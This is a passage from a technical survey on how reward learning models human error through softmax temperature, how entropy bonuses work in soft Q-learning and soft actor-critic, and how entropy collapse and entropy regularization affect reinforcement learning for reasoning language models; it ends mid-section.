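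An observer's ability to tolerate a wrong temperature depends on unlimited data and the freedom to rescale the reward. In practice, an observer may have only a few choices to learn from and consider only rewards of a certain size. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, finds that temperature matters a great deal under these conditions, and that assuming too little randomness is worse than assuming too much.

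Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that A is better than B by 2 or that the two are equally good. The person being observed chooses A nine times out of ten, which is close to what the softmax rule predicts if A is better by 2 and the temperature is 1.

| Temperature the observer assumes | Odds after ten choices |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 to 1 that A is better |
| 1 | 39 to 1 that A is better |
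| 0.1 | about 470,000 to 1 that A and B are equally good |

An observer who assumes too high a temperature reaches the right conclusion with less confidence than the evidence justifies. One who assumes too low a temperature is almost certain of the wrong conclusion, because a person with a temperature of 0.1 who liked A better by 2 would almost never choose B. A difference of 0.2 at a temperature of 0.1 fits the choices exactly as well as a difference of 2 at a temperature of 1, so this observer would have ranked A above B if it had also considered a difference of 0.2. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows for such rescaling, but an observer with a fixed list of candidate rewards may not be able to do it.

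Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring the temperature separately for each type of feedback. The person first gives feedback about a reward the researchers know, and the researchers choose the temperature that best explains the person's mistakes. In simulations with softmax choosers, this worked almost as well as knowing the true temperature. It also improved the results for people who were short-sighted or who cared mostly about the best moment of an experience, though knowing the actual bias often improved them much more. For people who were too optimistic about outcomes, a fitted temperature was no better than the default of 1.

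They also ran a study with seven people. Each person received five reward functions and, for each one, gave five demonstrations on a grid and answered five comparisons. The researchers made the controls slippery so that demonstrations would be difficult. For each reward function, they fitted the temperatures to the other four and then inferred the reward. Fitting improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

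The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind from reliable people, but comparisons were more informative from erratic ones. A system that overestimates people's reliability may therefore ask for the wrong kind of feedback and then trust the answers too much. The study shows that this can matter with real people, but it had seven participants and used a deliberately awkward interface, so it provides little evidence of how much this usually matters.

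### Demonstrators with different skills

People can also be reliable in one situation and unreliable in another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 demonstrators, each of whom knows only one shortcut. When all 20 are included, 19 of them ignore any given shortcut. If we treat this as a single choice and fit a softmax rule with a temperature of 1, ignoring the shortcut appears better by log 19, or about 2.94, although taking it is better. Giving each demonstrator their own temperature doesn't help, because they are equally skilled overall and differ only in which shortcut they know.

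Their alternative limits how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best possible total reward, and rules out any reward function under which someone exceeds their limit. It then picks the remaining function that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy seemed to fall short under the inferred reward. This error fell from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method that gave everyone a temperature of 1, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55.

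They found a similar difference with a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The reward learned by their method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The maximum-entropy reward did so only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They also prove that the maximum-entropy method can fail badly when each demonstrator has their own temperature, if those temperatures are fixed in advance. Their own method needs someone to supply each demonstrator's limits, which they acknowledge may be unknown in practice.

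Other recent work also replaces the single temperature with a more detailed model of error. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) assigns each demonstrator an overall level of expertise and estimates how likely each action is to be optimal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models people who overlook some features of a task. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might watch the length of the path and forget about the laptop underneath. An observer who assumed one temperature for the whole task would conclude that the person doesn't care about the laptop. In the paper's method, the robot instead asks for new demonstrations in which the person attends to the neglected feature, and gives these more weight as evidence about that feature.

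### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

The methods that correct for people's errors all use some outside information, such as a known reward, a limit on how badly people perform, or a request to pay attention to something. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that some such information is always necessary. It describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Behaviour shows only the combined result, and any reward function can produce any behaviour given some planner.

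A person might have no preferences and simply be built to act as they do. They might be perfectly rational and want only to perform the actions they perform. Or they might want the opposite of what they seem to want and always choose the worst way to get it. All three explanations predict the same actions, and watching the person in more situations doesn't rule any of them out.

Under the softmax rule, multiplying both the reward r and the temperature τ by −1 reverses the ranking of options but leaves every choice probability the same, because r/τ equals (−r)/(−τ). A person who takes A over B 73% of the time might therefore like A better and sometimes slip, or like B better and usually fail to choose it. Researchers exclude the second explanation by requiring the temperature to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption but doesn't come from the data.

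An observer can't reliably identify the true reward by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a short instruction, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Explanations in which the person has no preferences, or wants only to do what they do, need little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of someone's values and biases is more complicated than that.

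The last step is the weakest, because a person's behaviour is complicated, and a realistic account of it may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate it. Physicists look for simple laws behind a long record of events, and nobody objects that a list of the events would be simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their case for this step is mostly qualitative. But the problem of the reversed explanation doesn't depend on this step. The true explanation would be at best a few symbols shorter than the reversed one, and the choice of programming language could change which is shorter.

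Another possible solution is to learn people's biases from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues, who learned the biases and the rewards in separate steps but ran into significant practical difficulties. Ghosal and colleagues used a simple version of this approach when they fitted a temperature to a known reward. Their method avoids the impossibility result because the researchers know what the person is trying to achieve. But it assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals as when pursuing goals a researcher gives them.

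Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that an AI system could learn human values. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that the system could also use. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how many of these assumptions it would need. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough for the system to interpret everything people have written about psychology. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much someone will pay for something. Anchoring is usually considered a bias, but formally it looks much like a preference.

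In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, and a system could treat such differences as signs of bias. The comparison would add evidence that actions alone don't provide, but the system would still have to decide which source to trust. If someone smokes every day and says they wish they didn't, the smoking may be the mistake, or they may be saying what they think others want to hear.

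## Soft Q-learning and the entropy bonus for exploration

An artificial agent that learns by trial and error faces the same trade-off between exploration and exploitation as a player in the Horizon Task. Soft Q-learning addresses it by adding an entropy bonus to the agent's goal. The designer chooses this bonus, so the source of the agent's randomness is known. The bonus helps the agent explore, but it also changes which behaviour counts as best.

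### The soft update

Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′,b)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. As Rawat and Rust explain, the estimates converge to the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A common solution is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability. The random actions don't affect the target, which still assumes that the agent will choose the best action at every later step.

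Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, put the randomness into the goal instead. Their agent maximizes reward plus α times the entropy of its policy in every state it visits, so the target becomes

r + γ · α log Σ exp(Q(s′,b)/α)

Soft Q-learning replaces the value of the best next action in the Q-learning target with the soft value of the next state. Suppose the reward is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the next state has two actions with estimated values of 1 and 0. The ordinary target is 0.9. With an entropy weight of α = 1, the soft value is 1.31 and the target is 1.18.

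Repeated updates converge to the solution of the soft Bellman equation, and the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). Economists derive the same equations by assuming that people have preferences the observer can't see, whereas soft Q-learning makes entropy part of the agent's goal. Every action keeps some probability, so the agent never stops exploring. However, its estimates converge to values that include the entropy bonus, while ordinary Q-learning can explore at random and still learn the values for reward alone.

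An older method, Boltzmann exploration, applies the softmax rule to ordinary Q-values. It makes the current choice random but, unlike soft Q-learning, gives the agent no reason to seek out states where it can act randomly later. Haarnoja and colleagues regard this difference as crucial. The two softmax models of a demonstrator in inverse reinforcement learning differ in the same way.

### Sampling continuous actions

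A robot's actions are usually continuous, such as the force to apply at each joint. The sum in the soft value then becomes an integral that a computer can't calculate exactly. Haarnoja and colleagues estimate it by sampling actions, dividing each action's exponential by the probability density of drawing that action, and averaging the results.

The agent also needs a way to draw actions from the softmax distribution, so soft Q-learning trains a second neural network that turns random noise and the current state into an action. Each training step pushes a batch of the network's proposed actions towards higher Q-values and away from one another. Pushing the actions apart keeps the network from learning to produce only a single best action, so its actions spread out to approximate the whole distribution.

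### Three claimed benefits

Haarnoja and colleagues compared soft Q-learning with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns one action for each state. They wanted to know whether soft Q-learning could retain several solutions, explore better and learn reusable skills.

| Simulated task | Soft Q-learning | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Point with four equally good goals | reaches all four | commits to one |
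| Swimming snake with a bonus for going far enough forward | all runs learn to swim forward | 80% of runs |
| Four-legged robot in a maze with one of two passages blocked | all runs find the open passage | 60% of runs |

The snake earned reward for speed in either direction, so an agent that settled early on swimming backward never found the bonus beyond the finish line. In the maze, the two passages looked the same at first. Both tasks therefore favoured an agent that kept using more than one plan.

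In a test of reusable skills, a four-legged robot was first rewarded for moving quickly in any direction. With soft Q-learning, it learned to run in many directions, which gave it a head start when it was later placed in hallways and a U-shaped maze. Pretraining with DDPG was a poor start because the robot learned to run in only one arbitrary direction.

These experiments show that a policy with several options can outperform one that commits early. They don't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because DDPG lacked both the bonus and a stochastic policy. Haarnoja and colleagues also added separate noise to both methods' actions, so the bonus wasn't the only source of exploration.

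A larger entropy bonus didn't always produce more exploration. When a legged robot was pretrained with values of α, the bonus's weight, from 10 down to 0.01, it covered more ground at lower values, although its directions became less varied. The robot has to coordinate its movements to get anywhere, and a large bonus makes that harder.

### What soft actor-critic changed

In soft Q-learning, the Q-values describe the best possible policy, and the second network only tries to sample from it. The method therefore depends on how well that network does so. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, removed this dependence by estimating values for the policy the network actually has. The value of a state becomes

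V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]

where the average is over the policy's own actions. Training alternates between improving these estimates and moving the policy closer, in KL divergence, to the softmax distribution over Q. They prove that with finitely many states and actions, the exact version converges to the best policy of whatever type the designer has allowed. They also train two Q-networks and use the lower estimate, because a policy that seeks high estimates tends to find the ones that are too high.

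In soft actor-critic, the policy is usually a bell curve around a mean action, which is easy to sample from but has only one peak. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a single bell curve can't assign high probability to both left and right without also assigning it to straight ahead. The method therefore loses some of the ability to maintain several solutions, unless the designer uses a more flexible distribution.

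On standard simulated control benchmarks, soft actor-critic roughly matched other methods on the easy tasks and beat them on the hard ones, including a humanoid task on which DDPG made no progress. Soft Q-learning also learned every task, but more slowly and with worse final results than soft actor-critic.

Haarnoja and colleagues then compared soft actor-critic with a deterministic variant with fixed exploration noise and no entropy bonus. Over five runs of each on the humanoid task, the deterministic variant's results varied much more. This tests the bonus more directly than the comparison with DDPG does, but it still removes the bonus and the learned randomness together. It is also stronger evidence that the combination stabilizes training than that it helps agents find rewards they would otherwise miss.

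### Randomness after training

If the entropy bonus is meant to encourage exploration, designers should phase it out or make the agent stop acting randomly once it has learned. Methods differ in how they do this.

| Method | Bonus during training | Actions when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning, main tasks | α stays fixed | random |
| Soft Q-learning, adapting a pretrained robot | α falls to 0.001 within 20 of 200 training rounds | nearly deterministic |
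| Soft actor-critic, first version | α stays fixed | mean of the policy |
| Soft actor-critic, second version | α adjusts to keep average entropy above a minimum | mean of the policy |

The second version comes from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. The designer sets a minimum for the policy's average entropy, and the bonus's weight, α, rises when the policy is below that minimum and falls when it is above. Because the minimum applies to the average, the agent can act precisely in states where one action is clearly best and more randomly elsewhere. A policy that maximized only reward would normally have no randomness, so Haarnoja and colleagues expect the trained policy to stay at the minimum. The method therefore isn't designed to phase out the bonus as the agent learns.

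Testing with the mean action fits the exploration rationale, since the agent explores only during training. The first soft actor-critic paper calls a deterministic final policy "often beneficial" and reports higher scores with it. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, argue that this practice suggests the random policy wasn't the right thing to optimize. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning can train random policies without an entropy term. Their objection is a serious one because the learned values include the entropy bonus, and removing the randomness at the end doesn't change those values.

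### How the bonus changes the goal

Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. The first offers three actions worth 0 each, and the second offers a single action worth 1. An agent that maximizes reward goes to the second room. A soft Q-learning agent with α = 1 prefers the first, even though it can earn no reward there, because the three actions give that room a soft value of log 3, or about 1.10. The second room has a soft value of only 1 because a single action provides no entropy.

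The table shows what happens at other values of α. The last column is for an agent that trains with the bonus but always takes its more probable action when tested.

| α | Soft value of the room with three actions | How often the agent goes there | Average reward, acting randomly | Reward, taking the more probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.20 | 65% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 52% | 0.48 | 0 |
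| 0.5 | 0.55 | 29% | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | under 0.1% | 1.00 | 1 |

At α = 1, removing the randomness after training makes the agent perform worse, because it always goes to the wrong room. To fix this, the agent would have to relearn its values with a smaller bonus. Pitis notes that lowering α never reduces the average reward of an agent that has fully learned its softmax policy, so any benefit of the bonus for a fixed task has to come during learning.

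The size of the effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards in both rooms were ten times as large, the agent would compare 1.10 with 10 at α = 1 and almost always choose correctly. Haarnoja and colleagues found that soft actor-critic was sensitive to this scale. With small rewards, the policy stayed nearly uniform. With large ones, it learned quickly but then became almost deterministic and got stuck on poor solutions. They therefore introduced automatic tuning of α in the second version.

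The entropy bonus conflicts with expected utility theory, under which a lottery over three prizes of 0 is worth 0. Pitis, who applies that theory only to chance events, argues that the agent's own choices can be worth more because the agent can change them. This argument makes sense during learning, when an action that seems worth 0 may turn out to be better. It makes less sense in the example once the agent knows that all three actions are worth 0.

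The bonus also doesn't depend on how much the agent already knows. The room with three actions gets the same bonus of 1.10 on the first visit and the millionth. People in the Horizon Task put extra value on the machine they had seen less of, but an entropy bonus has no term for that.

### An uncertain task

Eysenbach and Levine asked which problems an agent would solve correctly by maximizing reward plus entropy. One is a task whose goal the agent doesn't know. Suppose a cookie is in one of two jars, with a 90% chance that it is in the left one, and the agent keeps looking until it finds the cookie. If the agent looks in the correct jar with probability π on each attempt, it needs 1/π attempts on average. The expected number of attempts is therefore

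0.9/π(left) + 0.1/π(right)

If the agent always looks left, the expected number of attempts is infinite, because it never finds a cookie in the right jar. Looking left 90% of the time takes 2 attempts on average, the same as an even split. Under the best policy, the agent looks in each jar with probability proportional to the square root of its belief that the cookie is there. It then looks left 75% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. An entropy-regularized agent with α = 1 follows this policy if its reward for each jar is half the log of the probability that the cookie is there.

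The argument works only if the agent can't remember where it has looked. With memory, it would try the left jar and then, if necessary, the right one, and would need only 1.1 attempts on average. Eysenbach and Levine compare their problem to a doctor who tries one treatment after another, but a doctor normally remembers which treatments have failed.

The result also changes the meaning of reward. If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the agent's behaviour is ideal for someone who thinks the first action is the right one with a probability of 88%. A designer who chose the rewards to measure how good the actions are has no reason to expect that probability to match anyone's uncertainty. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their general proof shows only that some such uncertain task exists, not how to find the reward for a given one. In their experiment with ten randomly generated five-option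 problems, they used the correct reward and the agent's policy converged to the best one. That confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real tasks have this form.

### An adversary who changes the reward

Their other answer is a game in which an adversary sees the agent's policy and then changes the rewards. The adversary picks any probabilities q and replaces the reward r(a) with

r(a) − log q(a)

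A high q(a) keeps the reward for action a close to its original level, but because the probabilities sum to one, the adversary must then raise the rewards of other actions more. The adversary hurts the agent most by setting q equal to the agent's policy, which makes the agent's average reward equal to its original expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Maximizing the worst case is therefore the same as maximizing the entropy-regularized objective with α = 1.

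For example, suppose two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. The softmax policy takes them 73% and 27% of the time, and the worst rewards the adversary can choose are 2 + 0.31 and 1 + 1.31. Both equal 2.31, so the adversary can't exploit the agent's preference for the first action. An agent that always took the first action would get only 2.

Eysenbach and Levine confirmed this on ten simulated problems with five actions each. But the guarantee covers only this family of changes, and a designer's mistake in writing the reward may fall outside it. If the designer mistakenly gives the best action a low reward, the bonus makes the agent try that action more often than it otherwise would, but the agent still favours the wrong action.

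### Robustness to changed surroundings

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) extended the argument to changes in the effects of actions. They proved that an entropy-regularized agent can secure a minimum reward across a range of altered environments. This range grows with the policy's entropy, so robustness requires a fairly large α.

To get the guarantee for one reward, however, the designer has to train the agent on a different, more pessimistic one. This new reward is the log of the original, which makes low rewards count more heavily, plus a bonus for situations whose outcomes are already unpredictable. Calculating that bonus usually requires a good model of the environment. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent trained in the usual way will keep earning its usual reward when conditions change. Eysenbach and Levine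 also note that the range of changes they consider differs from the ranges engineers normally use to define robustness.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In one, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and they added an obstacle only during testing. The agent trained without the entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-regularized agent used many routes and often got past it. In another, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst place to move the hole. Only the entropy-regularized agent still succeeded when the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither agent succeeded with larger shifts.

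When the puck was pushed aside partway through an attempt, only the agent trained with the largest entropy weight α coped with large disturbances. When the masses of simulated robots were changed, agents trained with a large α also did at least as well as agents trained with two methods designed for robustness.

Adding noise to an ordinary policy wasn't an adequate substitute for entropy regularization. In a navigation task, the noise helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also sent it into areas with a heavy penalty. The entropy-regularized agent had learned to act precisely near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

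One of their tests is less informative. They evaluated agents under the worst reward from the adversary's set, and only the entropy-regularized agents did well. But the average of that reward is expected reward plus entropy, so they scored all the agents on an objective that only the entropy-regularized ones had trained on.

In the obstacle test, the agent succeeded because it still acted randomly and some of its routes remained open. A designer who wants this robustness should keep the randomness at deployment, but one who used the bonus only for exploration should remove it. Even a deterministic policy may keep some robustness from varied training. In the second soft actor-critic paper, a four-legged robot trained for about two hours on flat ground and then walked on slopes, through wooden blocks and down stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues credit entropy maximization for this, but they did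 not compare the robot with one trained without it.

### A smoother objective

Randomness can also make learning easier by smoothing the objective. Suppose a vehicle earns 1 if it steers between 10 and 11 degrees and 0 otherwise. A policy that always steers at 5 degrees earns nothing, and neither does one that always steers at 6, so comparing them doesn't show which way to adjust the angle. If the steering angle instead varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the policy succeeds 2.5% of the time with a mean of 5 and 4.3% with a mean of 6. The comparison now shows that the mean should increase.

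In *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested whether this effect is separate from exploration. In a small grid world, they gave the learner the exact direction to improve in, so it didn't have to discover anything by sampling. Adding entropy still led to better solutions. In more complicated environments, they found that more random policies smoothed the objective, though how much this helped varied.

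Eysenbach and Levine object that smoothing the wrong problem doesn't necessarily lead to a good solution to the original one. In the steering example, even a perfectly centred policy with a standard deviation of 3 degrees succeeds only 13% of the time. The obvious remedy is to use the randomness early and then reduce it.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control two chaotic systems, using an entropy bonus that fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training. They trained ten agents at each of five starting values of α, including zero. They then added noise to the agents' observations, which had been noise-free during training.

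Agents that had started with a moderate bonus lost less performance than those without one. Larger bonuses helped further on the Lorenz equations, but on the other system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations, the largest bonus made the agents less robust again. Since all the agents had the same goal for the last three quarters of training, the early bonus must have led them to different solutions. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the more robust agents tended to have smaller network weights and policies less sensitive to changes in those weights. This correlation supports the idea that entropy steers learning towards smoother solutions, but it doesn't show that smoothness caused the robustness.

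The same pattern might appear in language models, where designers also use entropy bonuses, but text generation differs enough from robot control that the claim would need separate evidence.

### Tasks that need precision

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* describes control problems that require precise actions, where entropy-regularized methods fail but methods without the entropy bonus succeed. Its experiments show that the entropy term can mislead training on these problems, even though it improves exploration and robustness on others.

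The effect in the room example grows over time. Suppose a robot can follow a narrow path for ten steps, with only one safe action at each, and earn a reward of 5 at the end. It can also stay on open ground, where each step offers three equally good actions that earn nothing. With α = 1 and no discounting, ten steps on open ground have a soft value of 10 · log 3, or about 10.99, compared with 5 for the path, so the robot chooses the path only about once in 400 attempts. It prefers the path only if α is below 0.46.

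A robot that avoids the path also gets little practice on it, so its estimates there may stay poor. Automatic tuning helps if the task needs precision in only a few places, because the agent can meet the minimum entropy by acting more randomly elsewhere. If the whole task needs precision, the minimum forces the agent to make mistakes.

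## Entropy bonuses in training language models to reason

Developers train language models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This training doesn't infer anyone's preferences, so an entropy bonus here can't represent human error or hidden tastes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), classifies the bonus under exploration, and reasoning problems are a fairly clean test of whether it helps the model explore.

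Each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. A model may choose from about 150,000 tokens at each step, and one answer may take thousands of steps. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model answers each question several times. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

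### Entropy collapse

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run, the average entropy per token fell steeply and then slowly approached zero. The runs lasted 2,400 updates, but 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in test scores came in the first 200.

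The scores closely followed the formula b − a·exp(H), where H is entropy and a and b are constants fitted to each model. This implies a maximum score of b − a when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that performance improves by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left. The formula is useful for forecasting, but two quantities that both change fast and then level off can fit a smooth curve whether or not one causes the other.

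Some entropy is also lost when training succeeds, since a policy that maximizes only correctness doesn't need to stay random. The loss is harmful if it comes before the model has found the right answers. Suppose one model solves every problem on half its attempts, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both are right 50% of the time, but in eight attempts the first finds a correct answer to 99.6% of the problems and the second to only 50%. Training can reinforce only answers that the model produces, so the second model has nothing more to learn from.

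*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

### Why entropy falls

A language model gives each token a score z(a), called a logit, and applies the softmax rule to these scores. Raising one logit slightly changes the entropy by −π(a)·(log π(a) + H) per unit. Adding up the changes over all tokens, as *CE-GPPO* (2025) does in its derivation, gives

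ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

where the covariance is taken over the model's own choices. In the simplest version of training, each logit moves by η·π(a)·A(a), where η is the step size and A(a) is the advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens the model already favours also tend to have the higher advantages.

Suppose a model picks one token 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, for an entropy of 0.50. If only the more likely token leads to a correct answer, the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. One step with η = 1 raises that token's probability to 85% and lowers the entropy to 0.43. If only the less likely token leads to a correct answer, the same step lowers the more likely token's probability to 74% and raises the entropy to 0.57.

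Cui and colleagues measured the covariance during training and found that it stayed mostly positive, because the models' confident choices were usually better than their unlikely ones. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version for networks in which changing one token's score also affects others. They add that updating several times on the same batch of answers magnifies the effect. In their experiments, GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which updates only once per batch, lost much less.

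Scarce data makes the collapse worse. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, found much lower entropy when they trained on only a few examples from a field than when they trained on many. Mixing in a few hundred general questions reduced the collapse.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an entropy collapse in a single run, in which a model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates, a drop of 63%. Verma logged the endpoints and interpolated the curve between them. As the entropy fell, the model's answers to each question became more alike and began to earn the same reward. When all the answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. The run didn't crash, and its reward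 looked roughly steady, but the model had stopped improving.

### What a plain entropy bonus does

The obvious remedy is to add α times the entropy at each token to the objective. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, values of α from 0.0001 to 0.01, and different limits on answer length. The two tasks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

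With MATH answers limited to 512 tokens, the two smaller bonuses improved accuracy. At 4,096 tokens and above, every value of α reduced it. On Countdown, the largest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points even at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, nearly all the accuracy the model reached without a bonus.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the number of chances to make a mistake. At most points in an argument, only a few tokens make sense, and the bonus moves a little probability to all the others. If each step has a probability ε of producing a token that ruins the argument, an answer of T tokens contains no such token with probability (1 − ε)^T.

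| Chance of a ruinous token | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

The calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a bad token. Models sometimes notice and correct mistakes, so the calculation overstates the damage, but it shows why a bonus that helps with short answers can hurt with long ones.

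The size of the vocabulary matters too. Suppose one action is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. With α = 0.1 and ten actions, about as many as in a simple video game, the softmax rule gives the worthless actions a combined probability of 0.04%. With 150,000 actions, as in a large vocabulary, it gives them 87%.

The harm was small in some settings. With α = 0.001 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the bonus lowered the small model's accuracy on MATH from 57.0% to 56.6% and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.5% to 73.7%. Differences this small could be chance variation between training runs, so the finding that every bonus hurts on long answers may not extend to larger models.

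Larger bonuses can make entropy explode rather than collapse. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with α = 0.005, and its entropy exploded at update 40. The model then sampled almost evenly from its whole vocabulary and produced nonsense. Entropy did not explode with α = 0.001.

The entropy formula suggests why the threshold is so sharp. The bonus pushes up an unlikely token's logit with a force of about π(a)·|log π(a)|, which is tiny for a token with a probability of one in a hundred million. At one in a hundred thousand, the force is about 600 times as strong, so once unlikely tokens start to gain probability, the bonus pushes them up faster.

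Verma's search agent also produced noise when the bonus was large. Verma's tables are inconsistent on whether a smaller bonus made entropy explode more slowly or collapse again. Verma concludes that no constant bonus is stable, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. That is too strong as a general rule, since Jiang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found stable settings, though these didn't help much. Cui and colleagues also found plain entropy regularization ineffective.

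### Changing the clipping

Many training methods limit how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability. They stop adjusting it once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 80% can then rise to 96%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, even if it led to a rare correct answer.

The DAPO method raises the upper limit to 1.28, a change known as Clip-Higher. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) finds that a higher upper limit can slow or reverse the collapse, and that a looser lower limit makes it worse. For Verma's agent, Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse.

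Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to the tokens' probabilities. In *Recipe* (2025), the documentation of the training library verl gives the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
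|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Clip-Cov also kept the entropy of Verma's agent from collapsing or exploding. But that run used a different reward as well, and its 66.7% accuracy on one set of trivia questions came from only about 36 questions. On 500 questions, Verma measured 44.0% in one evaluation and 55.6% in another. The run shows that a developer can control entropy, but it is weak evidence of how much doing so improves accuracy.

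Rounding errors can undo these adjustments. Petrenko and colleagues found that common software rounds log probabilities to a 16-bit format before computing the ratio. Near −5, the values this format can represent are about 0.03 apart. The rounding errors raise the ratio on average, so tokens reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which favours collapse. When they removed this rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy under DAPO rose on a task where it had previously collapsed. Rounding errors may therefore have contributed to some of the collapses that researchers have reported.

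### Being selective about entropy

Another approach keeps the bonus but restricts where it applies. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) observes that words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, while most other words are nearly certain. Jiang and colleagues apply the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy, and only among the plausible tokens there. They also set a target, the model's entropy at the start of training, instead of always rewarding more entropy. Soft actor-critic's adjustable bonus also targets a set level.

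On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 44.2% to 46.1%, while a plain bonus raised it to 44.5%. Accuracy by majority vote over many answers rose more, from 48.7% to 54.6%. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes their majority-vote scores by 3.3 points.

Huang and colleagues apply their version, trust-region entropy, at every position. It includes only the most probable tokens that together make up 99% of the probability, so it does not reward spreading probability over the rest. The table compares it with the alternatives at α = 0.001.

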